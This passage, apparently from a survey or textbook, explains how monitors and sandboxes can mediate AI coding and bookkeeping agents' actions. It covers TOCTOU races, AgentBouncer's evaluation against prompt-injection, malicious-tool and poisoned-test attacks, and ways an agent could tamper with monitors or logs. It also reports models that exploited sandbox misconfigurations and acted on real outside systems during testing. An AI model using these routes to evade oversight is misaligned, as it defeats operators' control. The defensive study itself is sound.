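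The monitor and the kernel each interpret what a request refers to, and their interpretations can differ. For instance, the monitor Janus recorded the protocol of each network connection when an application created it, and consulted that record later. But applications can make an existing connection number refer to a different connection, and Janus's programmers had overlooked one of the system calls that do this. Janus could then check a request against the old protocol while the kernel used the new one.

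Experienced Unix programmers wrote this code and several other people looked it over, but nobody found the mistake until a rewrite several years later. The simple fix was to have the monitor get the current protocol from the kernel instead of keeping its own record.

The monitor and the kernel could also resolve the same file name differently. On Linux, a name beginning with `/proc/self` leads to information about whichever program looks it up, so the monitor found information about itself where the kernel would have found information about the application. Janus solved this by having the kernel resolve each name on the application's behalf, which also made the monitor several hundred lines shorter. Claude Code has a related problem when it splits a command by its own rules before the shell interprets it.

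Even if the monitor interprets a request correctly, the request can change before the kernel acts on it. A file name usually stays in the application's memory until the kernel needs it, so another part of the application may be able to alter it after the check. Janus copies the name into protected kernel memory and makes both the monitor and the kernel use the copy. The code for this is about a quarter of its kernel module. Copying the name doesn't prevent the TOCTOU flaw that Bishop and Dilger described, in which the name stays the same but starts to refer to another file.

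Garfinkel considered several rules against the file links that make this possible. One barred applications from creating links to protected files, another from creating or renaming any link, and a third from opening a file through a link. Each left a gap. The third, for example, applied only to the last part of a path, not to links among the folders leading to it. Garfinkel concluded that forbidding selected operations could not solve the problem in general.

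Denying a request can also do harm. Some programs start with administrator rights and then request that the kernel remove them. If a monitor denies that request and the program doesn't check whether it succeeded, the program keeps running with full rights. Garfinkel found this fault in several common services on the FreeBSD operating system. A monitor's designer therefore has to consider how programs react to a denied request.

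### Letting the trusted side perform the operation

Garfinkel, Pfaff and Rosenblum (2004), in *Ostia*, traced the races to the fact that the monitor checks a request but the kernel separately grants access. In their sandbox, also called Ostia, a trusted helper program does both. A small addition to the kernel stops the application from opening files or network connections itself. When it tries to open a file, code inside the application redirects the request to the helper. The helper checks the policy, opens the file and returns a *descriptor*, a handle to the open file that lets the application read or write at normal speed.

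Changes to the application's memory no longer affect which file the helper opens, because the application cannot alter the helper's copy of the file name. Kodathala and colleagues' gateway likewise runs its own stored copy of an approved request.

Delegation does not remove every race, because someone could still redirect a name while the helper is looking it up. The helper therefore has to use established techniques for opening files safely. But developers only have to get this right in the helper, whereas Janus depended partly on how each application opened its files.

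Ostia also needed much less code in the kernel, where a bug can expose the whole machine. Its kernel module had about 200 lines, compared with 1,400 for the second version of Janus. Each system had roughly 3,000 lines of code enforcing the policy outside the kernel.

Sandboxing slowed some operations. Opening a file took 31 microseconds in Ostia and 20 in Janus, compared with 4 outside a sandbox. A web server, a decompression program and an audio encoder slowed by at most 0.5%, but compiling a program took 24.5% longer because it involves many restricted calls. Garfinkel and colleagues considered compiling an unusual use of a sandbox, but coding agents do similar work all day.

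### What Linux's documentation advises

Linux has a built-in facility for filtering system calls, called seccomp. A basic seccomp filter runs inside the kernel and receives each call's number and raw arguments. For a file name, the raw argument is only the name's address in memory, and the filter cannot read what is stored there. The Linux kernel documentation's *Seccomp BPF (SECure COMPuting with filters)* says this makes filters immune to the time-of-check-to-time-of-use (TOCTOU) attacks common in earlier systems. The same document states that "System call filtering isn't a sandbox," and because filters cannot read file names, they cannot use them to tell a source file from a password file.

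Developers who want to check file names can use *user-space notification*. The kernel pauses the call and notifies a supervisor, a separate program that can read the name from the caller's memory. The supervisor can then tell the kernel to continue the original call, or it can perform the operation itself and give the caller the result, such as a handle to an open file.

Linux man-pages' *seccomp_unotify(2)* warns that seccomp's user-space notification mechanism "must not be used to make security policy decisions" about a system call. If the supervisor answers "continue", the kernel could execute something other than what the supervisor checked, because an attacker may be able to rewrite the call's arguments while it is waiting. Continuing is safe only if some other mechanism would block the rewritten call.

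The kernel documentation advises a supervisor to copy all the arguments into its own memory before deciding. The copy gives it one consistent set of arguments, but if it answers "continue", the kernel still uses the caller's version, which may have changed since. The supervisor can avoid this by performing the operation itself with its own copy, as Ostia's helper does. Linux's developers designed the mechanism for this use.

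### How AgentBouncer decides

AgentBouncer intercepts system calls and network traffic, but it also uses information about the tool call to interpret them. It turns each intercepted operation into an *access request*, which consists of the operation, the resource and, for files, whether the access is a read or a write.

It then checks whether its model has already decided the same request during this run, whether one of its 60 preset rules covers it, and whether an earlier permission for a whole folder applies. If none of these gives an answer, it refers the request to the *arbiter*, a language model that allows or denies it.

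Suppose the agent runs `pytest`. Python loads its libraries, which a preset rule allows. A test then writes a temporary file. No rule covers this, so the arbiter examines the request, allows it and extends the permission to the rest of the temporary folder. If a malicious test then reads the security configuration file, the arbiter may allow it because reading the file does no harm by itself. In the experiments, the arbiter allowed the read for three of the four ways of delivering this attack, but it denied every attempt to send the file to the outside server.

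The arbiter could recognise the theft because of the proxy. AgentBouncer blocks all direct connections to other machines, so outgoing traffic must pass through the proxy. The proxy decrypts web requests and gives the arbiter their full address and content. For other connections, the arbiter receives only the destination and port.

Along with each request, the arbiter receives the user's task, the tool call, the tool's description and the agent's stated reason for the call. It considers whether the request is necessary for the task and whether it is safe. It should deny an unsafe request even if it seems necessary, and it should require more confidence that a request is safe when the need for it is less clear.

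The arbiter may therefore allow a system call for one task and refuse the same call for another. For example, the file `~/.bashrc` contains commands that run when the user opens a shell. An agent that is supposed to add a folder to the shell's search path needs to edit this file, so the arbiter should allow the edit. An agent updating a project's README doesn't need to edit it, so the arbiter should refuse.

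Linux's warning is relevant to AgentBouncer, which also makes its decisions in a process outside the kernel. Joos and Pradel do not specify whether AgentBouncer then performs allowed operations itself or lets the original calls continue. It may open files itself, since it requires Linux 5.14, the first version in which a supervisor can hand over an open file and answer the call in a single step. But a supervisor cannot start a program for the calling process in this way, and Ostia needed an addition to the kernel to handle that safely. AgentBouncer uses an unmodified kernel, so it probably lets those calls continue. The attacks that Joos and Pradel describe do not try to change a request during the check, so their results provide little evidence about this risk.

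*AgentKernel* (2026) combines the layers in a different order. Before a tool starts, it considers the agent's identity, the origin of its inputs and the tool's declared needs, and computes a list of permitted system calls. Small programs in the kernel then enforce the list for the tool and everything it starts:

system calls issued ⊆ system calls on the list.

A malicious tool cannot go beyond the list, regardless of its description. But the list has to be right before the tool runs, and it is hard to predict which files and programs a test suite will need. AgentBouncer can wait to decide until a test tries to use one.

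### 340 attacks on a coding agent

Joos and Pradel evaluated AgentBouncer with mini-swe-agent, a coding agent that can run any shell command. They paired 85 malicious goals, such as deleting a system file or stealing data, with real programming problems. They created 340 attacks by delivering each goal in four ways: through instructions in the task description, through a malicious tool, through a planted script with an instruction in the task description to run it, and through malicious code that ran with the project's tests.

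Without a defence, 99.41% of the attacks succeeded. AgentBouncer reduced this to 10.59%. In runs without an attack, the agent solved 72.94% of the problems with AgentBouncer and 71.47% without it, a difference of about one problem in 85. Joos and Pradel tested five other defences on the same attacks and problems:

| Defence | What it judges | All attacks that succeeded | Attacks through project code that succeeded | Problems solved without an attack |
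|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Nothing | 99.41% | 100% | 71.47% |
| LlamaGuard-Prompt | The initial prompt | 84.12% | 98.82% | 75.29% |
| Drift | The task, plan and tool calls | 83.53% | 100% | 67.06% |
| AgentSentinel | System events, after they happen | 33.82% | 42.35% | 76.47% |
| AgentSpec | Tool calls, by fixed rules | 28.82% | 20.00% | 63.53% |
| LlamaGuard-Tool | The prompt and each tool call | 11.47% | 17.65% | 1.18% |
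| AgentBouncer | System calls and network requests, with the task and tool call | 10.59% | 7.06% | 72.94% |

Drift and LlamaGuard-Tool illustrate the two options for a monitor that cannot tell a harmless test run from a malicious one. Drift let the tests run, and every attack hidden in them succeeded. Drift also sees the *trajectory*, the record of earlier calls and their outputs, but that record contained no sign of these attacks. When the task description told the agent to run a planted script, Drift even included the script in its plan.

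LlamaGuard-Tool uses Llama Guard 4, a safety classifier from Meta, to judge each call. It refused 71.57% of the legitimate calls, so the agent solved only one of the 85 problems. Many attacks failed because the agent never got far enough to trigger them. A better classifier would refuse fewer legitimate calls, but it would still have to judge a `pytest` call without information about what the tests do.

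AgentSpec blocked most attacks made through project code by forbidding the agent to run Python at all. This rule also stopped the agent from testing its own work, and about a quarter of the agent's legitimate calls failed. AgentSpec's overall result may be too favourable, because its rules encode patterns from the same collection of attacks that Joos and Pradel used.

The mix of attacks affects the ranking. Half of the 340 attacks use malicious tools or project code, which hide the harmful action from monitors that see only the tool calls. These monitors did much better when instructions in the task description told the agent to run a harmful command, because the command then appeared in the call. LlamaGuard-Tool stopped all of these attacks and AgentSpec let 5.88% succeed, compared with 12.94% for AgentBouncer. Drift was designed for agents with a small set of fixed tools, and Joos and Pradel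 had to adapt it to an agent with an unrestricted shell.

AgentSentinel observes what happens on the machine, but it was often too late to prevent the harm, as with the deleted password file. It also classified the connection to the attacker as safe in 32 of 100 attacks that used the network, compared with two for AgentBouncer, whose proxy supplied the address and content. Of AgentSentinel's 36 false alarms in runs without an attack, 29 arose mainly because it checked an event against an outdated tool call. A monitor at a lower layer therefore has to match each event with the tool call that caused it.

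AgentSentinel can stop an action only by killing the process, so every false alarm made a tool call fail. AgentBouncer had more false alarms, affecting 3.42% of legitimate calls, but only 0.25% of calls failed. When it refuses a request, the program gets an ordinary permission error and can often continue. For example, if AgentBouncer refuses to let `ls` look up the names of files' owners, `ls` still lists the files but shows the owners' ID numbers instead.

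### What the arbiter adds, and what it misses

AgentBouncer's preset rules allow common requests but never deny any, so it depends on the arbiter to refuse harmful ones. In the test without the arbiter, every request outside the rules was denied. No attack succeeded, but the agent solved only seven of the 85 problems (8.24%), even with lenient scoring that accepts a change proposed as text if the agent never writes it to the project. Adding the arbiter raised the number solved to 62 but also let 36 of the 340 attacks through.

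In an average task without an attack, the arbiter made about eight decisions, which added $0.0036 (38%) to the cost of running the models and lengthened the task from 60 to 108 seconds. AgentSentinel used its model about 64 times per task and increased the cost by 364% and the time by 356%. The arbiter's extra 48 seconds matter little if the agent works unattended, but they could annoy a developer waiting for an answer.

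The 36 successful attacks came from six of the 17 categories, in which 30% of attempts succeeded. Most involved a step that did not look harmful by itself, such as reading a file that might be sensitive. In another category, the attack wrote malicious commands to `~/.bashrc`, and five of 20 attempts succeeded. The arbiter receives the name of the file but not the text the program is trying to write, so a useful line and a malicious one produce the same access request. A stricter arbiter with the same information would also refuse legitimate edits. Joos and Pradel suggest giving the arbiter the text.

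The extra context also gives an attacker a way to influence the arbiter. A prompt injection can affect both the task description and the agent's stated reason, which the arbiter receives even though it doesn't receive tool outputs. Attacks that put instructions in the task description succeeded 14.12% of the time, twice the rate of the other attacks. Most of the additional successes involved actions that were not clearly harmful, which the arbiter was more willing to accept when the task seemed to call for them.

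Reused decisions account for two of the 36 successes. AgentBouncer discards these decisions at the end of each run because the next task may need different permissions, but it treats them as valid until then.

Joos and Pradel tested AgentBouncer with only one agent. When they replaced the OpenAI model in both the agent and the arbiter with one from DeepSeek, AgentBouncer did slightly better, with 7.65% of attacks succeeding. They offer no formal guarantee and recommend combining AgentBouncer with strict limits on the agent's access. They also warn about effects that occur after the run, when AgentBouncer is no longer active. For example, an agent may save harmless-looking code that another system, such as an automated build server, executes later.

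## How can one show that every action passes a sound monitor?

AgentBouncer stops checking when the agent's run ends, so it does not cover saved code that a build server executes later. Whether this is a gap depends on what the monitor is meant to cover. Complete mediation means that every path across a given boundary goes through the monitor. Anyone who claims it has to say where the boundary lies and account for the paths across it. They also have to show that the agent can't alter the monitor and that the monitor's decisions are correct.

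### Drawing the boundary

A practical way to draw the boundary is to start with what needs protection. For the bookkeeping agent, this is the company's money, payee list and confidential invoices. The company then lists every channel through which the agent could change or disclose them.

"The agent" has to mean more than the language model. Ciliberto, Rudi and Tassi (2026), in *Proof-Carrying Contracts*, count every process that runs for the agent, including the model, the program that drives it and anything either of them starts. A script that the agent launches is then subject to the same limits as the agent. An inventory for the bookkeeping agent might look like this:

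| Channel | What the company does about it |
|---|---|
| The `pay_supplier` tool | Sends every call through the monitor |
| The bank's website, open in a browser | Blocks the site in the agent's sandbox |
| A script that the agent starts | Runs it in the same sandbox |
| A helper agent on another server | Gives it no payment tool, or uses the same monitor |
| The password for the bank account | Stores it only in the payment software |
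| A file that another program will run later | Keeps the agent from writing to that folder |
| The provider of the language model | Accepts that it receives the invoices the agent reads |

The last channel, the agent's connection to an outside model provider, is easy to forget. Ciliberto and colleagues point out that the provider receives whatever the agent sends it, even if the monitor checks every tool call. The company can accept this or run the model on its own machines.

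Passwords and other credentials need separate attention because they work from anywhere. If the agent can read the bank password and email it to someone, the recipient can make payments from a machine outside the sandbox. Ciliberto and colleagues therefore also mediate access to the resource itself. They call this *custody*. Only the monitor's software holds the credential, and the bank accepts payment instructions only from that software. This protects the account from other people and programs as well as from the agent.

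A handmade list of channels will probably miss some, so the sandbox should close every channel that isn't on it, following the principle of fail-safe defaults. According to Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026), a misunderstanding between Anthropic and a testing partner left a test environment connected to the internet. Two organisations that share a boundary need a single list that both have checked.

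### Searching a kernel for missing checks

One can look for unchecked paths inside a program by analysing its code. *Using CQUAL for Static Analysis of Authorization Hook Placement* (Zhang, Edwards and Jaeger, 2002) does this for Linux Security Modules, a framework for adding access controls to the Linux kernel. Programmers place calls known as *authorization hooks* in the kernel's code just before sensitive operations, and each hook lets a security module allow or refuse the operation. If a programmer forgets a hook, the operation runs unchecked.

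Zhang and colleagues used CQUAL, a tool that adds labels to the data types in a C program. They labelled each protected object, such as an open file, "unchecked" at first. Passing through a hook changed the label to "checked", and the functions that performed sensitive operations accepted only checked objects. CQUAL reported an error wherever an unchecked object could reach such a function. The analysis considers all the paths in the code it examines, while a test follows one path at a time.

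One of the errors was a TOCTOU flaw. A program asking to lock a file identified it by a number. The kernel looked up the number, checked the file it found, and then passed the number to another function, which looked it up again before setting the lock. The program could make the number refer to a different file between the two lookups. The code contained a hook, so someone searching only for missing hooks would probably have overlooked the problem. CQUAL reported it because the second lookup produced a new object that no hook had checked.

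The analysis showed that some check came first, but not that it was the right one. The label would have changed in the same way whether the hook was for reading a file or for locking it. People also had to decide which kinds of object needed protection.

Developers of an agent harness could use the same idea. The function that runs a tool could accept only an "approved call", a type of object that only the monitor's code can create. A programmer who forgot the check would get an error before the program ran. This technique covers only paths inside the harness, so the bank's website would still have to be on the inventory.

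### Assuming coverage and counting it

The Agentic Reference Monitor (ARM), a 2026 system presented in *Causality Laundering*, is a *proxy*, a program that relays messages between the model and its MCP tools. Its claim of complete mediation assumes that the agent has no other path to the tools. The paper acknowledges that the operator has to send all tool calls through the proxy, which the code alone cannot guarantee. If an operator also gives the agent a shell with network access, the claim becomes false even though ARM's code hasn't changed. The paper considers only a single agent, so its claim doesn't cover helper agents.

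Son (2026), in *Governed MCP*, instead counted the paths from agents to the system. In Son's experimental operating system, Anima OS, agents run in a sandbox and a gateway inside the kernel checks their tool calls. In the first version of the paper, Son claimed that the gateway mediated all 123 paths. For the July 2026 revision, Son rebuilt the program that lists the paths and ran it on the real system. The program listed 59 paths, of which the gateway mediated 43, and Son withdrew the earlier claim.

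| Kind of path | Total | Mediated | Only reads system information | Reaches nothing protected | Unchecked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Functions the sandbox offers to agents | 18 | 15 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| MCP tools | 20 | 20 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| System calls open to ordinary programs | 21 | 8 | 2 | 5 | 6 |
| All paths | 59 | 43 | 5 | 5 | 6 |

According to Son, ten of the 16 unmediated paths need no decision because they change nothing and reach no protected resource. The other six reach protected resources. Names such as `put`, `fetch` and `send_msg` suggest that these paths store and retrieve data and pass messages, which a policy on confidential data would need to cover. Son plans to add checks for these six in a later version and until then claims complete mediation only for the sandbox functions and the MCP tools.

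The share of mediated paths, 73%, is a poor measure of the system's security. It understates coverage, because ten paths need no check. It may also understate the risk from the remaining gap, because a single unchecked path can be enough to leak a file. The six named exceptions are more useful to an operator than the percentage, because the operator can close them or keep agents away from them.

The count covers only direct calls from the agent to the system. It leaves out bugs in the kernel, faults in the compiler that confines agents to the sandbox, and information that leaks through timing. It is also valid only for the version Son measured. The system gained four new database functions after the first version of the paper, so someone has to repeat the count whenever the software changes.

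### Keeping the monitor out of the agent's reach

Sending every action through a monitor doesn't help if the agent can change the monitor. Son criticises safety libraries that run inside the agent's process, because any code in that process can skip or overwrite the library, even if the library has no bugs. The check has to run with privileges that the agent lacks, which is why Son put the gateway in the kernel. ARM runs in a separate process, which protects its memory, but an agent with a shell under the same user account could still edit ARM's files or shut it down. Running ARM under a separate account or on a separate machine would prevent this.

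The policy needs the same protection. ARM fixes an agent's permissions at the start of each session. It also records a digest of each tool's argument format on first use and refuses later calls if the format has changed. This check would not detect a change in the tool's underlying code.

When a monitor relies on a language model, an attacker could also alter the model's file. Anima OS loads its checking model from disk without verifying a signature, and Son acknowledges that a substituted model would invalidate the whole system. Ciliberto and colleagues propose *remote attestation*, in which the hardware produces signed evidence of the software it is running. People who have inspected the monitor's code can then confirm that the hardware is running that code and not a modified copy.

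The log also has to be out of reach, or an agent could erase the evidence of its actions. ARM and Son's gateway both link their records in a *hash chain*. Each record r_k gets a digest that also covers the previous digest,

h_k = H(r_k, h_{k−1}),

so changing an old record changes every later digest. But somebody who can rewrite the whole log can simply recompute all the digests. The chain is useful only if a recent digest is stored where the agent cannot write, or if computing the digests requires a secret key. Son's current version uses a key. Its chain starts afresh each time the machine restarts, however, so the digests don't link the records from before a restart to those that follow.

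An operator can test much of this directly by running a harmless program with the agent's permissions. The program should try to write to the monitor, the policy and the log, and to connect to addresses that the sandbox should block. If any attempt succeeds, the configuration has a mistake.

### Proving a small kernel correct

A monitor that nobody can alter may still have bugs. The seL4 kernel is the best-known demonstration that a realistic low-level program can be proved correct (Klein, Elphinstone and colleagues, *seL4*, 2009). A small kernel like this provides only basic services, mainly keeping programs apart and controlling how they communicate. A monitor depends on the same separation, so such a kernel is a natural foundation for one.

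Klein and colleagues wrote a precise specification of what the kernel should do and proved, with a computer checking every step, that the C code never does anything the specification doesn't allow. So, among other things, the kernel never crashes. The last stage of the proof, from a detailed prototype to the C code, uncovered 160 bugs. Testing, early use and other analysis had found only 16 of them.

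The kernel had 8,700 lines of C and 600 lines of assembly code, and took about 2.2 person-years to design and write. The proof was about 200,000 lines long and took about 20 person-years, nine of which went into tools and methods that later projects could reuse. The proof assumed that the compiler, the hardware, the assembly code and the code that starts the kernel were correct. Later proofs removed some of these assumptions and added security properties, such as limits on which program can alter another's data.

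These figures show why Anderson wanted a mechanism small enough to analyse. ARM's enforcement code has about 910 lines, roughly a tenth of seL4's, although it also depends on Python, a graph library and the operating system. Son's gateway shares its kernel with about 194,000 lines of code, and a serious bug in any of them could disable the gateway. seL4's kernel-specific proof took 11 person-years, and at that rate, proving 194,000 lines correct would take about 245.

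That estimate reflects the methods of 2009. Ciliberto and colleagues argue that AI is removing the effort historically needed to write specifications and proofs by hand, and they cite a 2026 project in which a language model developed a substantial proof about a compiler. A proof that takes less effort to write still depends on its specification and assumptions, so people have to examine those just as carefully.

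### A proof with every call

Ciliberto and colleagues use this change differently. Their agent has to supply a proof with each tool call, and a program called the *Airlock* checks the proof and runs the call only if the proof is valid. Checking a proof is routine even though finding one can be hard, so the agent, which nobody has to trust, does the difficult work, and the trusted checker can stay small.

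The parties first write a *contract*, whose clauses must hold at all times. Write C(s) for "the clauses hold in state s". For each tool, a model describes every state that a call might lead to. The agent must prove that the model covers the call and that

C(s′) holds for every state s′ that the call could lead to,

whichever actual state lies behind what the agent can see. This resembles the condition an approval has to meet. The proof must also allow for changes while the agent prepares it and the Airlock checks it, up to a limit stated in the request. If more time passes, the request expires.

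Suppose a contract limits the bookkeeping agent to €5,000 and the Airlock's ledger has already reserved €2,600. The €1,840 Acme payment would bring the total to €4,440, so the agent can prove that the limit holds. A second payment of €1,840 would bring the total to €6,280, so no valid proof exists and the Airlock refuses the payment regardless of what the agent writes.

The central theorem states that the clauses hold at every moment from the start of the contract until it closes, whatever requests and proofs the agent submits. This is a statement about the Airlock's records. Further assumptions extend it to real money and to every possible agent, including a malicious one. For the Acme payment, the assumptions come to this:

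| Assumption | What it means for the payment |
|---|---|
| The checker accepts only valid proofs | It never accepts a false claim that the limit holds |
| The tool models include every possible effect | The model of a payment includes bank fees |
| The Airlock's own routine steps respect the contract | Opening or closing the contract cannot exceed the limit |
| The Airlock runs exactly as specified | Nobody replaces the amount after the proof check |
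| The records describe the world | Every instruction to the bank is in the ledger |
| The clauses are strong enough | Keeping the ledger within €5,000 keeps the real charges within €5,000 |
| The agent is isolated | It can affect payments only through calls that the Airlock runs |

Isolation requires that nothing the agent does apart from those calls can change the outside world, the Airlock's records or a tool that is already running, whether through files, network connections, shared memory or messages to other programs. A running tool may receive only the arguments that the Airlock fixed when the call began. Ciliberto and colleagues suggest meeting these conditions with a container or small virtual machine that has no network connection, except perhaps to the model's provider, and no access to the Airlock's files, memory or credentials.

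Without isolation, the agent can pay through the bank's website and spend more than €5,000 while the ledger still shows €4,440. The ledger is then wrong, so the theorem no longer guarantees anything about the money actually spent. If the tool models were expanded to include any payment the agent might make at any time, no call could be proved safe, and the Airlock would refuse every call.

The proof guarantees only that an action satisfies the contract. If the clauses limit the total but not the recipients, the agent can give a valid proof for a €1,840 payment to a fraudster. Ciliberto and colleagues checked their mathematical results with Lean, a program for verifying proofs. They have not yet measured whether agents can find the required proofs in time, or whether people can write contracts that express what they want, so the design's practical value is still unknown.

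### Facts that are only probable

Some policies depend on facts that no program can establish with certainty. A company may forbid its agent from sending personal data to a vendor, but a classifier can only estimate whether a file contains any. In *Efficient and Sound Probabilistic Verification for AI Agents*, Solko-Breslin, Mudrakarta and colleagues (2026) calculate an upper bound on the probability that an action would break such a policy. The monitor blocks the action if the bound is too high.

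In their main example, an agent removes sensitive data from file A, combines the result with file B and sends it to a vendor. File A is sensitive with probability 0.9 and file B with probability 0.2, and the redaction tool fails with probability 0.1. If these events were independent, the risk from file A would be 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09, and the total risk would be

0.09 + 0.2 − 0.09 × 0.2 = 0.272.

But the events may be related. The tool might fail precisely on the kind of data that file A contains, in which case the risk from file A is as high as 0.1. The cases in which file A leaks might also be ones in which file B is harmless, so that the two risks add up in full. The worst case is therefore

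0.1 + 0.2 = 0.3.

If a rule blocks any action whose risk is 30% or more, the agent can send the file under the first calculation but not under the second. The difference can be much larger. If the agent runs the same redaction tool twice, assuming that the runs fail independently lowers the calculated failure rate from 10% to 1%, although the tool may well miss the same data both times.

Calculating the exact worst case takes too long for complicated sequences of actions. Solko-Breslin and colleagues use a faster approximation and prove that it never falls below the true worst case. A monitor that uses it may block more actions than necessary, but the approximation does not introduce underestimates of its own.

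The input probabilities have to be measured. If a redaction tool makes no errors in 100 trials, its true failure rate could still be as high as about 3% at 95% confidence, so the cautious input to the monitor is 3%, not zero.

Solko-Breslin and colleagues tested the method on recorded sequences of agent actions from two benchmarks, using three risk limits. It blocked every action whose exact worst-case risk was over the limit. On one of the benchmarks, a method that assumed independence blocked only 60% to 70% of those actions. The new method took 0.2 to 0.3 seconds on average. But the researchers generated the input probabilities at random, and they left out the more complicated sequences because they could not calculate the exact risk for them. The results show that the approximation is accurate on small cases, so they can't be used to estimate how often a real agent would leak data.

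The bound also becomes less useful as a task gets longer. If an agent combines 20 files, each with a 5% chance of being sensitive, the worst-case chance that at least one is sensitive is 100%, compared with 64% if the files are independent. A monitor that uses the worst case would soon block everything or keep asking the user. A more serious limitation is the assumption that attackers cannot influence the tools' errors. Someone who controls a file's text may be able to make the classifier misread it, and an error rate measured on ordinary files then no longer applies.

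### Can a language model be part of the monitor?

One way to handle a language model that nobody can verify is to keep it out of the trusted computing base and limit the effects of its mistakes. ARM uses no language model in its decisions, because a defence that relied on the model under attack would share its weaknesses. In Ciliberto and colleagues' design, the agent can use any model to search for proofs, because the checker rejects faulty proofs. *Kairos* also limits its model, using it only as a bounded oracle.

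A model can also supply a judgement that no formula can express. Ciliberto and colleagues give the example of a contract that lets an agent book only hotels rated at least 7 out of 10. Before the work starts, both parties agree on a model and a prompt to produce the ratings. The Airlock records each rating, so the agent cannot keep asking until it gets a better one. The theorem then guarantees that the agent books only hotels with a recorded rating of at least 7. It doesn't guarantee that those hotels are good, since a hotel could write its description to get a high rating from the model. A mistaken rating can lead the agent to book a poor hotel, but it cannot take the agent over its budget, because that limit doesn't depend on the model.

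The alternative is to let a model make security decisions and accept a measured error rate. Son's gateway combines fixed rules with a language model, and either can block a call. In a test with 37 dangerous and 64 harmless calls, the gateway let 7 of the dangerous calls through and blocked 9 of the harmless ones. The fixed rules are the part one could hope to verify, but without the model they stopped only 10 of the 37 dangerous calls.

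Son wrote and labelled the test cases, and there were few of them. Missing 7 of 37 is compatible with a true miss rate of up to about a third, even for calls of the same kind. An attacker who can try many wordings may succeed even more often. The default settings also allow a call that the model classifies as dangerous with 70% to 90% confidence, and only record a warning.

The harm such errors can do depends on what the fixed rules already guarantee. For the Acme payment, rules can fix the account and the amount, and a model can check whether the invoice looks odd. If the model misses something, the loss is at most €1,840, and the money goes to an approved account. For a test suite, fixed rules can keep the tests inside a sandbox, but they cannot easily distinguish useful file changes from harmful ones. Developers can verify the sandbox's limits and measure the model's errors within them.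 If those errors would do too much harm, tightening the limits is better than seeking a better test result, because an attacker could still cause more errors than the tests measured.

### Removing a channel

Removing the channel altogether is often the most reliable way to tighten a limit. After its models took unintended actions on real outside systems during tests and internal work, Anthropic suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations in October 2026. It announced the decision in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*.

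Without an internet connection, no monitor has to decide which web requests are harmless, and a misjudged request cannot affect a real website. But some tests become less realistic or impossible. For example, a test of how well an agent uses the web would need saved or simulated pages, which may behave differently from live ones. Suspending internet access also doesn't settle how to monitor agents whose ordinary work requires it.

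Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a classifier for detecting channels that should not exist. It looks for models that aggressively probe or try to leave a test environment, or that unexpectedly gain internet access. If it flags an attempt, it blocks the tool call before the call runs, ends the task and alerts a person. This is a sensible second layer, but removing the connection is more reliable because a classifier can miss an attempt.

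Someone still has to confirm that the connection is gone. Anthropic reviewed transcripts of recent evaluations run inside its sandbox tooling and found no case in which a model had broken through the sandbox to reach outside resources. It did find several sandbox configuration mistakes that models had used, although none of these cases compromised an outside system.

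## Can the permission be part of the action itself?

Removing a channel prevents any work that needs it. A less drastic option is to give the agent *capabilities*, which let it reach a few specific things and nothing else. A capability is an unforgeable reference that both names an object and carries the right to use it. Someone with the company's bank login can pay any account number they enter, whereas a capability might allow payments only to Acme's account.

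### References in place of names

Dennis and Van Horn of MIT introduced the word "capability" in 1966, according to *Early Capability Architectures*. In their design for a system that would run many people's programs at once, every computation has a list of capabilities. Each entry points to an object, such as a segment of memory, and specifies what the computation may do with it, such as read it or run it as a program. The program refers to an object by its position in the list and the system looks up the entry, so the program can't use an object that isn't in its list.

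Such a list suits language models, which can only output text. The harness can keep the list and let the model write "use payment right 1". If the model copies those words into an email, the recipient can't use them to pay anyone, because they work only with this agent's list.

Later systems developed the idea into the *object-capability model*, in which programs and resources are all objects, and one object can act on another only through a reference it holds. An object can get a reference in four ways:

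- It held the reference when the system started.
- It created the other object.
- Its own creator gave it the reference at the start.
- A third object that holds references to both of them passes one along.

Reading text does not give an agent new references. An invoice can contain any account number its author likes, but reading it does not give the agent a reference to that account.

### The confused deputy

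The best-known argument for capabilities is a story about a lost billing file. In *The Confused Deputy*, Hardy (1988) calls the story nearly true and sets it about eleven years earlier at Tymshare, which sold time on shared computers.

Tymshare's customers used a compiler, a program that translates other programs into a form the machine can run. Customers could tell it which file to write debugging output to. Tymshare had also modified the compiler to collect statistics on which features of the programming language people used, and to store them in a file called STAT in the same folder as the compiler. To allow this, Tymshare gave the compiler permission to write to any file in that folder, including BILL, which held the billing information.

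A customer learned the name of the billing file, BILL, and entered it as the destination for the debugging output. When the compiler tried to open BILL for writing, the operating system confirmed that the compiler had permission and opened the file. The compiler then overwrote the billing information.

The compiler was a *deputy*, a program that acts for others while holding authority of its own. *Proof-of-Continuity* (2026) defines the problem formally. Write Priv(U) for the user's rights, Priv(D) for the deputy's, and (o, r) for the right to perform operation r on object o. The deputy is confused if

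(o, r) ∉ Priv(U), (o, r) ∈ Priv(D),

and the deputy exercises (o, r) as a consequence of a request from the user.

Complete mediation would not have saved the file, because the operating system did check this access. It correctly found that the compiler was allowed to write to BILL, but it could not determine whether the compiler was acting for Tymshare or for the customer.

Hardy considered the obvious repairs. The compiler could refuse output files in other folders, but customers had good reasons to use them. It could refuse files in its own folder, but someone with legitimate access might want output there. It could refuse BILL by name, but the folder held other sensitive files, and programmers would have to update the compiler whenever they added another. The code that wrote the debugging output was correct until Tymshare gave the compiler the extra permission.

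Tymshare then added a way for a program to state whose authority it was using for each request. This worked for the compiler, but other programs soon needed more than two authorities, some of which had nothing to do with files.

With capabilities, Tymshare would give the compiler a reference to STAT, and a customer who wanted debugging output would pass in a reference to the output file. The customer would have no reference to BILL and so could not pass one. The compiler would need no file names. It could not use Tymshare's permission on a file the customer chose, because each reference comes with its own permission.

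*Capability Myths Demolished* (Miller, Yee and Shapiro, 2003) uses the term *ambient authority* for authority that a program exercises without selecting it, like the compiler's permission to write to its folder. Capabilities force a program to select, but a badly written program that tries every reference it holds until one works could again use the wrong one.

### A bank login or a right to one payment

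A bookkeeping agent with the company's bank login is in the same position as the compiler. It gets its authority from the company but takes the account number from the invoice. If hidden text in the invoice gives a fraudster's account number, the agent may use the company's authority to pay someone who couldn't have moved the money directly.

Suppose instead that the payment software reads the account number from Acme's payee record and creates a right to make one payment of up to €1,840 to that account. The harness adds this right to the agent's list, and the agent has no other way to pay.

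| What goes wrong | Agent with the bank login | Agent with the payment right |
|---|---|---|
| The invoice gives a fraudster's account | Can pay the fraudster | Has no reference to that account |
| The agent misreads the amount as €18,400 | Can pay €18,400 | Cannot pay more than €1,840 |
| The agent repeats the call | Can pay twice | Has used up the right |
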